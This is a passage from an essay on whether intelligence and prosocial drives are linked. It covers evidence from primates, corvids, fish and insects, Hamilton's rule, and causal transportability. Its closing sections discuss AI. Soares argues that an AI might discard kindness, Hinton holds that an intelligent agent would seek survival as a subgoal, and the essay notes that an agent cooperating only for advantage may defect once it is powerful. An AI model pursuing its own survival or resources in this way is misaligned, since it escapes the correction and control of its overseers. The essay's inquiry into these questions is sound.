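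Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe criticized the hypothesis in 2015. Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik replied, and Thornton and colleagues answered the reply. One objection is that adults in the test feed each other without being asked, whereas wild callitrichids give food almost entirely to the young, mostly by letting a begging youngster take it, and often resist. Reports of food passing between wild adults largely describe thefts by the dominant female. If unsolicited gifts between adults hardly occur in nature, it is unclear how they could be an adaptation for raising infants. A defender could answer that a real motive may appear only when an experiment makes giving easy, but that answer makes the link to infant care harder to test.

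Another objection is that allomaternal care includes care by fathers, which is common in species that form pairs, whereas cooperative breeding requires help from animals that are not parents. A correlation with allomaternal care could therefore reflect care by fathers as much as care by helpers. Thornton and colleagues also see no reason why helpers should need different motives from those that already lead fathers to give care, such as a response to hormones or to an infant's cries.

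Thornton and colleagues are most critical of the claim about brains. Help with the young may save a mother energy, but that energy could go to more offspring, larger bodies or longer lives rather than larger brains. In callitrichids it seems to have gone to offspring, since they reproduce faster than any other primates and have small brains for their size. Lack of time probably doesn't explain their small brains, because callitrichids split from their nearest relatives that breed without helpers some 20 million years ago, whereas the human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage only about six million years ago.

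In their reply, Burkart and van Schaik conceded that there is little evidence that cooperative breeding poses special cognitive challenges. They argued that it first makes animals more tolerant and generous, which then improves their performance in social tasks as a side effect. In their view, larger brains follow only under certain conditions. They also suggested that the hypothesis may apply only to primates. Thornton and colleagues objected that almost no result would then count against the hypothesis, and they asked for a mathematical model with definite predictions.

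Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, have since restated the case for humans. Larger brains take longer to mature, which slows reproduction and could cause a population to decline. They argue that our ancestors avoided this problem because they already shared child care, which allowed mothers to have children more often. In this account, shared care made greater intelligence possible rather than resulting from it, though evidence from a single lineage can't settle the order in which these traits appeared. Neither side of the dispute holds that primates become helpful because they become more intelligent.

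### Differences between groups of one species

Another weakness of the primate scores is that Burkart and colleagues tested only one group for eleven of the fifteen species. They tested five groups of marmosets, three of capuchins, three of children and two of spider monkeys. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021) examines whether the result would have been the same with several groups of every species.

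In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (2021), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues let chimpanzees from neighbouring communities provide a valued resource to their companions at some cost to themselves. Most of them gave more as the study went on, and they gave more often when others could benefit than when nobody could. But the more tolerant communities gave more than the others. A researcher who tested only one of these communities could have formed quite a different view of chimpanzees.

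Other researchers doubt that chimpanzees in such experiments intend to help. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) gave two groups of chimpanzees the same action to perform. In one group, the action released a box of food to a partner, and in the other, it stopped the partner from getting food. The chimpanzees performed the action regardless of its effect.

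Bonobos have a gentler reputation than chimpanzees, but they raise the same problem. *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition* (MacLean, 2016) describes experiments in which bonobos shared food more tolerantly than chimpanzees, even with strangers. But *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm* (Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on a group of thirteen bonobos in which the adults showed no prosociality in either task. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* (van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ape's group predicted its tolerance at meals better than its species did.

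Differences between groups add noise to a species' score. On average, this noise isn't biased toward either explanation, so it is unlikely to have created the entire advantage of allomaternal care, though luck plays a larger role with only fifteen species. Noise can more easily hide a weak effect, so it casts more doubt on the conclusion that brain size has no effect than on the conclusion that care has one. Burkart and colleagues also found the relationship with care when they analysed the 24 groups separately (P = 0.003), but that analysis could not account for shared ancestry.

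### Crows, jays and magpies

If shared care makes animals more generous, the pattern should reappear in a lineage that evolved cooperative breeding separately. Corvids are a good choice because about 40 per cent of their species, across several genera, breed cooperatively. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the group service test for 72 birds from eight corvid species in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020). A bird that landed on one perch tipped a seesaw, bringing food within reach of another perch, but it had to stay in place until a companion had taken the food.

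Horn and colleagues also considered the *self-domestication hypothesis*, which holds that helpfulness is a by-product of selection against aggression. They used nesting in colonies as a sign of such selection, because colonial birds have to tolerate close neighbours.

| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Nests in colonies | Food provided by each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Yes | 98%, 64% |
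| Carrion crow | Yes | No | 57% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Yes | 33% |
| Rook | No | Yes | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | No | 70%, 0% |
| Common raven | No | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | No | 16% |
| Siberian jay | No | No | 0%, 0% |

The cooperative breeders did well, but some of the scores are hard to interpret. Only three of the twelve rooks got used to the apparatus. The Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild, where they had more to distract them. The group of New Caledonian crows that scored zero had only two birds, and in the group that scored 70 per cent, one juvenile provided nearly all the food.

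Individual birds also differed greatly. Only twelve of the 72 landed significantly more often when they could feed a companion than in both control conditions, so one or two such birds could determine a group's score. *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, a later study that used the group service test, counts the prosocial individuals in a group instead of measuring the percentage of food provided.

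Horn and colleagues found that birds from cooperatively breeding species landed more often on the perch that fed others. In a model that accounted for shared ancestry, the estimated effect was about ten landings, with an interval from just above zero to nearly twenty. Among males, colonial nesting predicted landings and cooperative breeding hardly mattered, while the reverse was true among females.

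Horn and colleagues then repeated the main analysis eight times, leaving out a different species each time. Four analyses gave the same result as before, and two added colonial nesting as an important factor. Without the large-billed crows, cooperative breeding became only marginally important. Without the jackdaws, a model with no explanatory traits was among the best. When they repeated this for each sex, all eight analyses of males agreed with the original result for males, but only two of the eight analyses of females agreed with the original result for females. So the link between colonial nesting and helpful males is fairly robust in this sample, but the link between cooperative breeding and helpful females could have disappeared if one species had behaved differently.

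The corvid sample contains only two cooperative breeders, so it adds at most two origins to the two in primates. In all four cases, the cooperative breeders helped more than relatives that don't breed cooperatively. Callitrichids helped more than capuchins and squirrel monkeys, and humans helped more than chimpanzees. Azure-winged magpies helped more than Siberian jays, which are probably their closest relatives in the sample, and carrion crows helped more on average than any other crow species tested. This agreement is encouraging, but with only four comparisons, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.125.

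The same four comparisons provide almost no support for the idea that more intelligent species help more. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and helped more. Capuchins have much larger brains than marmosets, and some of them crack nuts with stones, yet they helped less. The two corvid comparisons are roughly ties in intelligence, since Horn and colleagues see no reason to think the less helpful corvids are less intelligent. So one comparison supports premise 2, one counts against it and two are inconclusive.

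Ravens are particularly hard to reconcile with the premise. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens matched chimpanzees in a test of self-control, and ravens also do well in many other cognitive tests. In *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*, Massen, Lambert and colleagues (2015) gave eight young ravens bottle tops that a bird in the next compartment could exchange for food. The ravens passed one on in 16 of 320 chances, and two birds made 15 of those transfers. They also pushed 13 bottle tops into the next compartment when it was empty. They had learned what the tokens were worth, because they exchanged nearly every one they could redeem for themselves.

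Parrots could eventually provide a few more comparisons. In *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) used the seesaw to test African grey parrots, blue-headed macaws, eclectus parrots and galahs. These species last shared an ancestor 60 to 85 million years ago, so they are about as independent as parrots can be. But only the eclectus breeds cooperatively, and the experiment included just five of them, all from one group. Cooperative breeding is very rare in parrots, so even a much larger experiment could add few independent origins of it.

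### Brains and life in groups

One reason many people think intelligence and kindness go together is that intelligent animals tend to live in groups. The *social brain hypothesis* is one explanation for this tendency. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, live in larger groups. He argued that keeping track of companions, their relationships and their likely behaviour takes a lot of brain tissue. On this view, group life selects for intelligence. The hypothesis does not address whether intelligent animals become more willing to help.

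An animal can also use social intelligence against its companions. MacLean notes that chimpanzees had failed cooperative tests with humans, and first gave clear evidence of knowing what others can see when they competed with other chimpanzees. This fits the older idea of "Machiavellian intelligence", that primate minds evolved in an arms race of manipulation and deceit. MacLean thinks humans are unusual because they combine skill at reading other minds with a motive to share goals and information. He treats the skill and the motive as separate and leaves open whether they evolved together.

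Selection on temperament seems to have changed how dogs cooperate without making them more intelligent overall. MacLean describes evidence that animals bred for tameness respond better to cooperative signals, such as a pointing hand. Dogs respond to these signals better than wolves do, although dogs have smaller brains for their size.

Even the link between group size and brain size is uncertain. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham analysed more than 140 primate species, a much larger sample than Dunbar's, and allowed for body size and ancestry. Diet predicted brain size, while group size and other measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because fruit provides more energy and takes more skill to find.

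Brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence, so direct tests of behaviour are valuable. In 2014 MacLean and colleagues reported tests of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, including primates, birds, rodents, dogs and elephants. In one of the two tasks, an animal had to reach round to the open end of a transparent tube instead of grabbing at the food through the side. Species with larger brains in absolute terms showed more self-control. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, but those in larger groups did not. Ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, don't fit the pattern, because they do as well as chimpanzees.

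Later analyses explain some of the disagreement. In 2019 Andreas Wartel, Patrik Lindenfors and Johan Lind tested every combination of six common predictors of primate brain size and found that the apparent cause depended on which predictors and data they used. In 2023 Mark Grabowski and colleagues used a method that allows for measurement error and for slow adaptation to new conditions. They found that relative brain size increased when lineages moved to more complex societies and decreased when lineages began to eat more leaves, so both sociality and diet matter.

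If Grabowski and colleagues are right, complex social life probably contributed to primate intelligence, which would help explain why so many intelligent animals live in groups. It would not be evidence that intelligence makes them helpful, because these analyses did not measure helping. Baboons, for example, live in large, complex societies, yet they often threaten one another.

### Intelligent loners and helpful insects

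Animals that have only one or two of intelligence, group life and helping are more informative than further examples of animals with all three. Octopuses solve problems but mostly live alone, and they sometimes eat each other. Yet in 2020 Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues described octopuses that hunt alongside reef fish and occasionally punch one, which may keep the fish away from the food or discipline it. An octopus can therefore manage its hunting partners without showing any sign of caring about them.

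Nobody has given octopuses a fair equivalent of the group service test, and it would be hard to design one for a solitary animal. Octopuses may have some willingness to help that their way of life never brings out, but a defender of premise 2 can't count that possibility as evidence.

Orangutans help each other in experiments, although adults spend much of their time alone. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues list a study of token exchange among the great apes in which an orangutan's pointing led its partner to hand over a valuable token 80 per cent of the time. In another study, orangutans exchanged tokens reciprocally. Orangutans also use tools and recognize themselves in mirrors. If the ancestor of the great apes lived in groups, as most monkeys and apes do, then the orangutan lineage largely gave up group life but kept its intelligence.

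Orangutans are therefore evidence that an ape can be intelligent without living in a group. They do help each other, so they are not evidence that an ape can be intelligent without helping. Their help in these studies often followed a gesture, so it was at least partly reactive, and reciprocal exchange can benefit even a selfish animal. Orangutans also keep some social ties. A mother and her offspring stay together for years, and any concern for others may have developed from that bond.

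High prosociality with low intelligence is much more common than the reverse. In *eusocial* species, adults of different generations live together and share the care of the young, and most seldom or never reproduce. A worker honeybee has about a million neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain, and spends much of her life feeding larvae, cleaning cells and collecting food for the colony. In 2017 Erik Frank and colleagues described African ants that raid termite nests and carry their injured nestmates home, where most of the injured recover.

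The more than 14,000 known species of ant all descend from one eusocial ancestor, so they count as one origin of eusociality. Termites are another, and eusociality also arose several times in bees and wasps, and separately in a few other animals, including naked mole-rats. Extensive helping by animals with small brains therefore has more independent origins than high intelligence does. In 2015 Sean O'Donnell and colleagues compared 29 species of wasp and found that the social species had relatively smaller mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain used for learning and memory. Living in a colony may reduce how much of this tissue each wasp needs.

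Premise 2 could still be true, because it allows prosocial drives to have causes besides intelligence. But the more such causes there are, the less we can learn about what intelligence contributes from a list of intelligent, helpful animals. Chimpanzees and dolphins might help for the same kinds of reasons as animals with far smaller brains.

A defender could also deny that ants have prosocial drives at all. In the 1950s, Edward Wilson and colleagues found that workers would carry a living nestmate to the refuse heap if it smelled of oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. Workers that make this mistake may be following simple rules, with no interest in how their nestmates fare. On this view, an animal can want to help another only if it knows how its actions affect the other, and that knowledge requires some intelligence.

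Prosocial behavior may not take much intelligence. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes how rats will open a door to release a trapped companion, though they may partly want the company. In 2025 Wenjian Sun and colleagues reported that mice lick an unconscious cage-mate, bite at its mouth and pull out its tongue, which clears its airway and helps it recover sooner. The mice may not know their actions have this effect.

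In *Prosocial and antisocial choices in a monogamous cichlid with biparental care*, Satoh, Bshary and colleagues (2021) found more selective helping in the convict cichlid, a fish less than ten centimetres long whose males and females form pairs and guard their young together. A male got the same food in either of two compartments, but entering one of them also dropped food into the neighbouring tank. When his mate was in that tank, he chose at random for two days and then began to prefer the compartment that fed her. When the tank was empty, he kept choosing at random. The female's position and behaviour had no detectable effect on his choices, so she didn't seem to be asking for food.

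Satoh and colleagues conclude that an animal doesn't need a large forebrain for proactive prosociality. The male fish in their experiment treated recipients differently. They fed an unfamiliar female when their mate was out of sight, but not when they could see their mate in another tank. When the neighbour was a rival male, they chose the compartment that left him without food more often than chance would predict, although they would have lost nothing by feeding him. However, the experiment involved only ten or twelve males in each condition, and nobody knows what a fish wants when it makes such a choice.

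## Reproduction, kinship and mortality as conditions common to all evolved minds

A male cichlid that feeds his mate, a marmoset that pulls food toward a companion and a worker bee that feeds larvae have very different brains. But all of them descend from animals that reproduced, all have relatives, and all will die. Each of these conditions can produce helpful behaviour in both clever and simple animals. Researchers can allow for contact with kin and length of life because these vary between species, but descent by reproduction does not vary among known animals.

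### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour an animal that helps another at its own expense. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their *relatedness*. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is usually 1/2 between parent and offspring or between full siblings, 1/8 between first cousins and 0 between strangers.

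Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own to help her sister raise three extra. Relatedness times benefit, rb, is then 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick she gave up, so the helping gene spreads. If she gave the same help to a cousin, rb would be only 0.375, and the gene would decline. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks to reverse this. As *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains, a gene spreads if it leaves more copies than its alternatives, whether those copies pass through the helper or the recipient.

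Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, estimated all three quantities for a small bird they had studied near Sheffield since 1994. Predators destroy most of its nests, and some birds that lose a brood late in the season go on to feed another pair's nestlings. Each helper added an average of 0.292 male offspring that survived to breed locally. The average relatedness between helper and brood was 0.16, so this gain was 0.0467 in units that count the helper's own genes. Help also made the father more likely to survive, which added 0.0012. The total gain was 0.0479, and helpers lost 0.0287 because they were less likely to survive to the next season.

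The gain exceeds the cost by about 67 per cent, but both estimates are uncertain. Birds that had a chance to help but didn't were less likely to survive, apparently because they were already weak, so Hatchwell and colleagues had to infer how well strong birds would have survived without helping. At the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for extra recruits, the gain would be about 0.019, less than the estimated cost.

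Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided these difficulties by simulating robots, which let them set r, b and c. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall, and a robot that delivered one could keep the reward or share it among the other seven. A small neural network with 33 connections, each set by one gene, controlled each robot. The robots that scored best passed on the most genes. After 500 generations, sharing was common wherever relatedness was greater than c/b, and it was close to zero among unrelated robots.

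Helping evolved among the robots because they had inheritance, selection and relatives, even though they had no ancestors in common with any animal and hardly any intelligence. In the first generation, before selection had acted, their genes were random and they shared about half the time.

Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, a more general version covers all natural selection, even when relatedness (r) is 0, which leaves room for debate about what it explains. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, found that the cost in this version can differ from the cost an experimenter would measure by making an animal help. The rule also describes only which behaviour spreads, whether an animal does it by reflex or because it wants its relatives to do well.

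### How care spreads beyond kin

Parental care is the most familiar example of Hamilton's rule. Offspring carry half of a parent's genes, and a few meals can decide whether a newborn lives, so care often helps the offspring much more than it harms the parent.

A parent cannot inspect genes, so it has to rely on cues that sometimes mislead, such as a smell, a call or the presence of a small animal in its nest. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports a six-year study in which mothers adopted young to which they were not closely related. The adoptions did not improve the young's survival, and the study attributes them to misdirected care. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* cites reports of adoption in 120 mammal species. Not all of these adoptions are necessarily mistakes, since some adopters take in relatives and some may benefit in other ways.

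Long-tailed tits recognize kin by calls that they learn while growing up. Many still feed unrelated broods, although Hatchwell and colleagues found no sign that these helpers benefit. Selection can preserve the habit as long as helping increases the helpers' inclusive fitness on average. A motive that evolved for kin may also be triggered by non-kin, so an animal's concern for strangers doesn't show that intelligence has widened its sympathies.

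### Mortality and the value of help

Help is worth most to an individual that would otherwise die. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, chimpanzees orphaned before the age of five usually die, according to *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees*. Some adults adopt orphans, share food with them, protect them in fights and wait for them when the group travels. A creature that could not starve, fall ill or lose a fight would gain nothing from this help. The benefit to the recipient, b in Hamilton's rule, would be zero, so selection would not favor costly help at any degree of relatedness.

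A limited life can also reduce what an animal loses by helping, since an animal near the end of its breeding years has few future offspring to lose. Long-tailed tits face a smaller version of this limit every spring, when it becomes too late to start another nest. Hatchwell and colleagues found that males that became helpers and males that did not gave up breeding at the same point in the season, so the helpers had not sacrificed a brood of their own.

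Vulnerability can make it advantageous to harm others as well as to care for them. Male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. Both nursing and infanticide would have been less likely to evolve if lives were not limited and bodies not fragile.

### Long childhoods and large brains

A growing brain uses a lot of energy before it works well enough to make up for that use. A young animal with a large brain therefore needs others to feed it, often for years. A long adult life then gives it time to benefit from what it has learned. Slow development and long life could in this way favour both intelligence and devoted care, even if neither of those traits produced the other.

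Comparative data fit this idea. In 2010 César González-Lagos and colleagues found that mammals with larger brains for their body size tend to live longer. In 2023 Michael Griesser and colleagues compared 1,176 bird species and found that relative brain size was larger in species whose parents invest more in their young, for example by spending more time feeding them. Measures of adults' social and ecological lives added little to the prediction. But clever animals may also live longer because they avoid danger, so brain size and lifespan could each influence the other.

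Humans have an extreme version of the same combination. A newborn human's brain has about 30 per cent of its adult mass, compared with about 40 per cent in chimpanzees. Burkart and colleagues describe helpless infants, large brains, late maturity, long adult lives and shared child care as a set of traits that reinforced one another.

### Causes that vary and causes that never do

A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, makes the problem easier to see:

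```
        long childhood and long life
             |                |
             v                v
       intelligence --?--> prosocial drive
```

The arrow with the question mark represents premise 2, the claim that the pattern in animals reflects a link between intelligence and prosocial drives. Suppose there is no such link, but length of childhood has a correlation of 0.7 with both intelligence and helpfulness. Intelligence and helpfulness will still have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 across species, because length of childhood is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things vary together. Length of childhood differs between species, so a researcher can adjust for it by comparing species whose childhoods are equally long. Among those species, intelligence and helpfulness will not be correlated.

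Biologists already study several factors of this kind. *Variation in helper effort among cooperatively breeding bird species* reports that helpers do more in species where they are more closely related to the brood. Kingma (2017), in *Direct benefits explain interspecific variation in helping behaviour among cooperatively breeding birds*, found that helpers also do more in species where they have a better chance of inheriting the territory. A comparison of intelligence and helping could include both factors.

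However, adjustment can also remove real effects. In the primate experiments, brain size had no significant effect once allomaternal care was in the model. If larger brains had led some species to share child care, and shared care had then made them generous, the model would have hidden this effect of brain size.

Descent by reproduction can't be a confounder among animals, because it never varies and so can't make two other things vary together. But the link between intelligence and helping might still depend on it. Similarly, experiments on the Earth's surface correctly show that a longer pendulum swings more slowly, and they don't need to adjust for gravity because it is nearly the same everywhere there. The relationship is causal, but it depends on gravity, which none of those experiments removed. In orbit, a pendulum of any length floats instead of swinging.

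Such a constant condition doesn't affect premise 2, but it could undermine premise 3, the extension to minds in general. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, points out that evolved intelligence has increased the reproduction of the line that carries it. This is true of crows, apes and octopuses, even though they became clever separately. She also thinks that the human brain may have grown through sexual selection, as the peacock's tail did. If mates preferred kindness as well as cleverness, the two could have grown together in humans for a reason that applies only to creatures that court.

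### Carrying a result to another population

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when researchers can carry a causal result from the population they studied to a different one. They call this property *transportability*. In their method, a researcher draws the causal diagram and marks every variable whose causes may work differently in the new population. If measured factors z account for all the relevant differences, the researcher can use the formula

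P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here P refers to the population studied and P\* to the new one, and do(x) means that someone sets x to a chosen value instead of observing it. The sum runs over the values of z. The researcher finds the result separately for each kind of case, then weights each result by how common that kind of case is in the new population.

Suppose that a fixed increase in intelligence adds 10 points to a measure of helping in species that live among kin and 2 points in species that don't. If half of the species studied live among kin, the average effect is 6 points. In a new population where only a tenth do, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points. We can calculate this new average because both effects, 10 and 2, were measured in the species studied.

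Now let z indicate whether a mind descends from ancestors that reproduced under natural selection. Every animal studied does, so the data provide no estimate of the effect for minds that don't. If the new population consists of such minds, the formula requires a number that nobody has measured, and testing another thousand species would not supply it. A theory of how intelligence produces concern for others could fill the gap if it showed that the mechanism works without reproduction, but the conclusion about machines would then rest on that theory.

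### Octopuses, sterile workers and unrelated helpers

All animals descend from others by reproduction, but some lack other conditions that usually accompany it. Octopuses are intelligent, yet most live for only a year or two and never live with their parents, so intelligence does not require a long life or a long childhood under a parent's care. Lacking both might explain why octopuses show so little concern for one another, though a single lineage is weak evidence.

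Octopus mothers are devoted to their eggs. In 2014 Bruce Robison and colleagues reported that a deep-sea octopus had guarded one clutch for 53 months. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, which lie near the eyes, from brooding females. They stopped brooding, began to feed again and lived much longer. This form of care therefore depends on a hormonal signal, which an animal can presumably lose without becoming much less intelligent.

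Sterile worker ants can't reproduce, but their mother does, and she passes on the genes that make her daughters helpful. A mind can therefore have drives shaped by its ancestors' reproduction even if it can't reproduce itself. These drives can also be narrow, since ants that feed their nestmates will often attack ants from another colony.

Unrelated helpers provide a test of whether helping depends on kinship. *Occasional cooperative breeding in birds and the robustness of comparative analyses* reports that in 93 per cent of cooperatively breeding bird species, the helpers are offspring that have stayed with their parents. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) studied an exception over 40 breeding seasons, the superb starling of Kenya, which lives in large groups that include many non-relatives.

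The starlings helped closer relatives more often, and an increase in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 was associated with a 76 per cent higher rate of helping. But males that stayed in their birth group still gave 62 per cent of their help to non-kin. Individuals switched between breeding and helping over the years, so they could return help they had received. Earl and colleagues found that birds had helped each other in 142 of the 528 pairs where this could have been observed. After allowing for kinship, they estimated that birds in such pairs helped at 2.7 times the rate of birds in other pairs. The pattern came mainly from birds that had joined from elsewhere. Because the study was observational, some other bond between the birds could explain part of it.

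Animals don't have to be related to help each other. But unrelated starlings still share an evolutionary history in which helpers could have more offspring, either because others returned the favour or because a larger group was safer.

### Soares on the contingency of kindness

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that human kindness depends on details like these, and that an AI trained to cooperate would probably not acquire it. He is responding to people who expect training among other agents to instil compassion. In his account, kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and win trust, and so leave more children, but other traits could serve the same purpose, including a record of honesty or a mind that partners can inspect.

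Soares adds that even an agent that adopts other people's goals as its own could do so in many ways. It might adopt only some of them, lose patience sooner or respond to different kinds of cheating. He thinks most ways of settling these details would produce something humans would not recognize as kindness.

He gives empathy as an example of a human peculiarity. He finds it plausible that people model other minds with the same machinery they use to model their own, so imagining another person's pain could easily become painful. An AI with a very different architecture could predict that someone is in pain without anything in it that functions as pain. An AI that reflects on its own goals might also notice that its kindness applies only in some situations and resolve the inconsistency by discarding the kindness instead of extending it.

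*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument to other evolved species. Aliens that were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved to track exact degrees of kinship and never developed general goodwill. Soares and Yudkowsky write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders. They still think kindness is more likely in an evolved society than in an AI, so they treat evolution in groups as relevant evidence.

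Soares argues persuasively that kindness has alternatives, but he doesn't show how often evolution or training would produce them. He presents his account of empathy as a hypothesis. Some fish, birds and rodents also help others, though their brains are quite unlike a primate's, which counts against a narrow reading of his claim. So helping doesn't depend on every detail of human ancestry. It could still depend on what all these animals share, and human sympathy for strangers could depend on much more.

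### Cooperation without kinship

A defender of the coupling claim can reply that cooperation doesn't need relatives. In 1971 Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour helping a stranger if the stranger is likely to help in return. In 1981 Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton analysed this idea with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

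In a single round, defection always scores more than cooperation. Let w be the chance that the players meet again after each round, and let one of them play *tit for tat*, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. A partner who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − w) points in total. One who always defects expects 5 + w/(1 − w), because tit for tat cooperates with a constant defector only in the first round. If w is 0.9, the cooperator expects 30 points and the defector 14, but if w is 0.2, the cooperator expects 3.75 and the defector 5.25. With these payoffs, once w reaches two-thirds, no other strategy scores better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself does.

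This calculation doesn't involve genes, so it could apply to minds that never evolved. An intelligent agent should also be better at recognizing partners, remembering what they did and foreseeing future rounds. This is a good reason to expect intelligence to promote cooperation between parties that need each other and will continue to deal with each other. Mortality works against cooperation, because a shorter life leaves fewer rounds.

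However, an agent can cooperate for advantage without caring about its partners. If it helps only because it expects a return, it will stop when the last round of a repeated interaction approaches, or when its partner can no longer reward or punish it. Such an agent is following a plan and doesn't have a prosocial drive as defined in the coupling claim. This objection matters most for an agent much more powerful than its partners, since it has the least to gain from their goodwill.

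Trivers's own theory complicates this rejoinder. He suggested that friendship, gratitude and guilt evolved because they help people manage exchanges of favours. If he is right, people can like their friends without calculating what each friendship is worth, even though the liking evolved because it benefited their genes. But this caring evolved through generations of selection on the emotions of creatures that could not work out every exchange in advance. An agent that can work them out, and that has no such history, might cooperate just as reliably while the exchange lasts without acquiring the emotions.

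### The parallel argument about dominance

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun use the same reasoning in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) to argue that people should worry less about AI. They say people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain rank and reproduce, but in their view it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

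In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that in humans "reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", because natural selection is competitive. He sees no law requiring intelligent agents to become megalomaniacs.

If this argument works against dominance, it works equally well against kindness, because care for the young and loyalty to friends also evolved alongside reasoning. Zador and LeCun come close to this point when they speculate that descendants of elephants might associate intelligence with cooperation instead of rank, though those elephants would also be generalizing from their own history. Anyone who discounts human conquest as evidence about how other intelligent beings, including machines, would behave because it is a product of evolution must also discount the kindness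 of dolphins and chimpanzees, and vice versa.

The symmetry holds for drives that selection creates, but an agent can also seek power or survival as a means to something else. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked about survival instincts in AI, says that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it needs to survive. Such an agent needs no evolved survival instinct, because most goals are easier to reach if it still exists.

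Cooperation and control of resources can both be subgoals. An agent that takes control of resources as a means to some other end can do as much damage as one that enjoys ruling. However, an agent that helps others as a means to an end provides the same benefits as one that cares about them only while helping serves that end.

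## Whether evolution run again would produce social intelligence

Animals in every lineage reproduce, have relatives and die, yet few lineages have become both clever and helpful. Evolution may be bound to produce animals with both traits, such as elephants and crows, on any planet like Earth. If they instead depended on a series of lucky events, they would be a poor guide even to other evolved minds.

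### Gould's replay and its two readings

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" and replaying it from the distant past. He drew on the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies that preserves animals from about half a billion years ago, some so odd that they seemed to belong to no living group. Gould argued that a biologist living then could not have predicted from the animals' designs which would survive, and that the survivors determined which body plans later animals would have. If others had survived, he doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again".

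Biologists have since placed many of the odd animals on early branches of living groups. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, think this leaves the dispute open, because a new classification doesn't explain why some lineages survived and others died out. They also note that Gould accepted that physical laws set broad channels for evolution, but thought that chance events decided nearly everything interesting within them.

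*Contingency* is the dependence of an outcome on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The philosopher John Beatty found two different experiments in Gould's book (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*). In one, life starts again from exactly the same state, and only chance events such as mutations differ. In the other, the starting state is slightly different.

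An outcome can pass one test and fail the other. A marble released from one exact spot on a ridge may always roll into the same valley, but it may roll into another if released a centimetre to the left. A lottery machine gives different numbers from the same start, but nudging the balls beforehand doesn't change the odds. Neither test involves a radically different start, which matters most for premise 3, the claim about minds in general.

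### Conway Morris and the case from convergence

Simon Conway Morris also made his name with research on the Burgess Shale, but he came to the opposite conclusion. According to *Natural History*, he is a leading proponent of the view that natural selection largely erases the accidents of history. His main evidence is *convergence*, the evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, both evolved flippers, and insects and spiders have evolved to resemble ants more than 70 times. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris argued that the problems of living have few good solutions and that evolution keeps finding them. He thought something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once complex life existed, though planets with life might be very rare.

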